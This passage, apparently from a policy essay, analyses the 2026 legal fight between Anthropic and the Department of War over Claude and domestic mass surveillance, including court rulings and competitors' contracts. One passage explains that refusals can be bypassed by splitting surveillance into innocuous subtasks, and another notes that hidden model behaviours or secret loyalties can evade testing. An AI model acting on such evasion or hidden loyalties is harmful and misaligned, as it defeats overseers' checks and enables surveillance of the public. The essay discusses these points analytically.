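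The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

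### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. One, passed in 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier when an adversary might sabotage a national-security system. The other, from 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review decisions made under it.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. Her injunction (Lin, 2026) left the department free to stop using Claude and move to other providers. The government appealed a week later, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026).

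On 8 April the D.C. court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Part of her evidence came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael signed a memo on 2 March calling Anthropic a "hostile party" and an unacceptable threat, but two days later he emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

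The D.C. court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but disagreed with her about the department's motive, which they thought was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than its views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

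Anthropic asked the full D.C. court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in force when the D.C. court decided its case, though Axios had reported that the government was expected to appeal.

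Neither court decided whether the surveillance Anthropic refused to support would be lawful. Lin ruled on how the government had punished a critic, and the D.C. judges ruled on what counts as a supply chain risk. Both rulings left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

### Reasoning from latent capacity

Amodei's case against domestic mass surveillance rests on what AI could let the government do with data it can legally obtain. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argues that AI can turn this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. The government's legal authority hasn't changed, but a law that was tolerable when a profile took an analyst a week now permits mass profiling.

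Germany's constitutional court reasoned in much the same way about the 1983 census. But Amodei wrote as a supplier and asked only to keep two clauses in a contract.

The wording of those clauses matters most if the danger is a later government. If Congress changes the law to allow more surveillance, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans stays in the contract, while a clause that permits any lawful use expands to cover whatever the new law allows, without renegotiation. The lawful-use clause also lets the buyer's own lawyers judge what is lawful, at least until a court hears a case, which took years for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

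Amodei says such surveillance is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. That is partly true, but Congress has also considered the problem and failed to act. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Amodei can point out that both parties supported the bill, and the department can reply that it never became law.

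In emails to the department, Amodei also gave the more practical reason that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove that worry, but they would strengthen the argument from latent capacity, because a more reliable model would assemble more accurate profiles.

The ban also protects only Americans. Anthropic supports AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so its terms would not stop an agency from using Claude to profile the population of another country. Foreign intelligence collected under Section 702 also includes many messages that Americans send abroad. Amodei's statement doesn't explain where foreign intelligence ends and domestic mass surveillance begins.

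### The case for leaving it to elected governments

Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The D.C. majority similarly held that the president and the Secretary of War should balance the risks of a new technology, in a passage quoted in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

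Amodei agrees that the military should make military decisions, and says Anthropic's two limits concern broad areas of use, not individual operations. Two episodes make that distinction look less clear. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Deciding exceptions this way would give the company a say in operations. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The department took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

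The Fourth Amendment and the general requirement of a court order for wiretapping people in the United States also restrain the military. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal. If so, a clause forbidding it would have barely restricted the department. But officials could still reasonably worry about a dispute with the company over what "mass surveillance" means. Parnell's assurance also depends on that definition, because buying millions of people's location records and analysing them with AI may be lawful, and Amodei would call it mass surveillance.

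The argument that elections can correct a government's misuse of technology is also weaker for domestic surveillance than for weapons, because a government that spies on its opponents, as Poland's did in 2019, can tilt the election in its favor.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The parts of its agreement that OpenAI published let the department use its models for all lawful purposes, within existing law and the Pentagon's own policies. After criticism, OpenAI announced in early March that the two sides had agreed to add that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, where it could keep its own safety software running, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved.

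OpenAI's limit covers the bought data that worries Amodei, so on paper the two companies' positions are closer than their public quarrel suggests. Critics focus on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because an agency that obtains Americans' messages while collecting foreigners' can say that it did not set out to do so. Before OpenAI added the limit, Amodei told his staff in a memo that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater". He was criticising his main competitor, and he apologised for the memo's tone after it leaked.

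Google and xAI accepted a lawful-use standard too. According to press reports, xAI agreed to it for classified systems in February. Google's classified agreement, signed in April, reportedly says that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance and should not be used for it without appropriate human oversight. That wording seems to allow such surveillance if a human oversees it. Google also reportedly accepted that it cannot veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with the Pentagon and filed a brief, in their personal capacities, supporting Anthropic.

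### What a supplier's limit can stop

Lin's order describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude:

1. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which includes refusing some requests.
2. Separate software watches for harmful activity and can sometimes step in.
3. Customers agree to a usage policy that rules out certain applications.

Claude Gov has a weaker second layer. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't stop the model. The usage policy is "purely contractual", because Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it. Anthropic gave sworn evidence that once Claude is running on the department's systems, the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government did not rebut this evidence in Lin's court.

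That evidence helped to show that Anthropic could not sabotage a military operation. It also shows how little the contract can do to prevent surveillance. If the department used Claude to profile protesters, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak, a lawsuit or an official who objected. To enforce its ban, the company would need to see what officials asked Claude and be able to cut off their access, which is the power the government feared it had. OpenAI's arrangement may let its staff see more, but outsiders don't know how much they can see or what they would do if they saw an abuse.

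A contract still has some value, because an official who doesn't want to build a database of protesters can point to the clause, and Anthropic could refuse to supply newer models after a breach. The D.C. majority treated Anthropic's continuing role as part of the risk, reasoning that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department can't use models that stay "trapped in amber". But withholding newer models might not stop a government intent on surveillance, since last year's model might be good enough.

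A trained refusal is more likely to last than a contract clause. It stays in the model after delivery, so the company doesn't need access to enforce it, and a hostile Secretary can't remove it by cancelling the contract. The D.C. court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Trained refusals can also hinder an agency's work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model suit its mission.

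Users can also get around refusals with tricks, as Hussain's tests of ChatGPT showed. A government can do so more easily by splitting the work into small tasks. An official can ask for a summary of one person's purchases without mentioning that the program will repeat the request for ten million others. Amodei's point about scattered records therefore applies to the model as well as to the law, because no single request has to look like mass surveillance.

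A supplier's refusal also does little to stop a buyer who can use another model, and a cheap, downloadable one is enough for reading everyone's messages. Refusal matters more for harder work, such as designing the system and joining incompatible databases, where the best models have an advantage. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which roughly indicates how long replacing a supplier takes. If a tool would let a regime do 20b of added harm a year, as in the earlier calculation, a six-month delay would prevent 10b. That delay is worth having, particularly if opponents can organise in those months, but it is temporary.

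A determined government would not have to accept a company's refusal. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have tested whether the government can use it to force a company to drop its limits. Officials can delete a clause quickly, but they need engineers to remove a refusal trained into a model, and those engineers might decline to help.

### Does refusal move unchecked power to companies?

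The public doesn't elect an AI company's directors, and the directors can change their minds. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for surveillance that violates international norms. Anthropic could do the same under new leaders or pressure from shareholders. In Pettit's terms, people who rely on a company's good intentions are like the slave with a kind master.

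A company could also abuse this power by supplying one administration and refusing the next, or by hiding restrictions from the buyer. The government told Lin's court that it feared undisclosed guardrails reflecting the company's "private view of morality", according to Lawfare. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that the government's lawyers also said AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the department tests each new version before using it. But tests can miss a hidden behaviour, and a company that can build in a refusal could also build in the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues fear.

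Refusing to help with surveillance is still a smaller power than being able to watch people. If Anthropic declines a surveillance contract, it doesn't learn anybody's secrets, and the government can try another company. The objection would be much stronger if one company had far better AI than all the others, because its refusal would come close to a veto. It is also stronger against limits that a company keeps private or waives case by case than against a published limit that applies to every government customer. Anthropic reportedly offered such case-by-case exceptions by telephone.

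An AI company has a good reason to refuse some lawful surveillance, provided that its limits are narrow, public and consistent. Suppliers may also become a more important check on rulers if software replaces officials. But a company's limits can't replace a law. If Congress banned agencies from buying Americans' location records and browsing histories, the ban would apply whichever supplier's model an agency used and whatever the contract said. A later majority could repeal the ban, but the companies' own limits would remain unless the government had already forced the companies to drop them.

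The answer depends partly on the pending cases. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Congress could also settle the matter. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence spending bill before Congress in July would forbid the department to designate an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would protect a company that refuses, but the department could still give the work to another company that accepts the terms.
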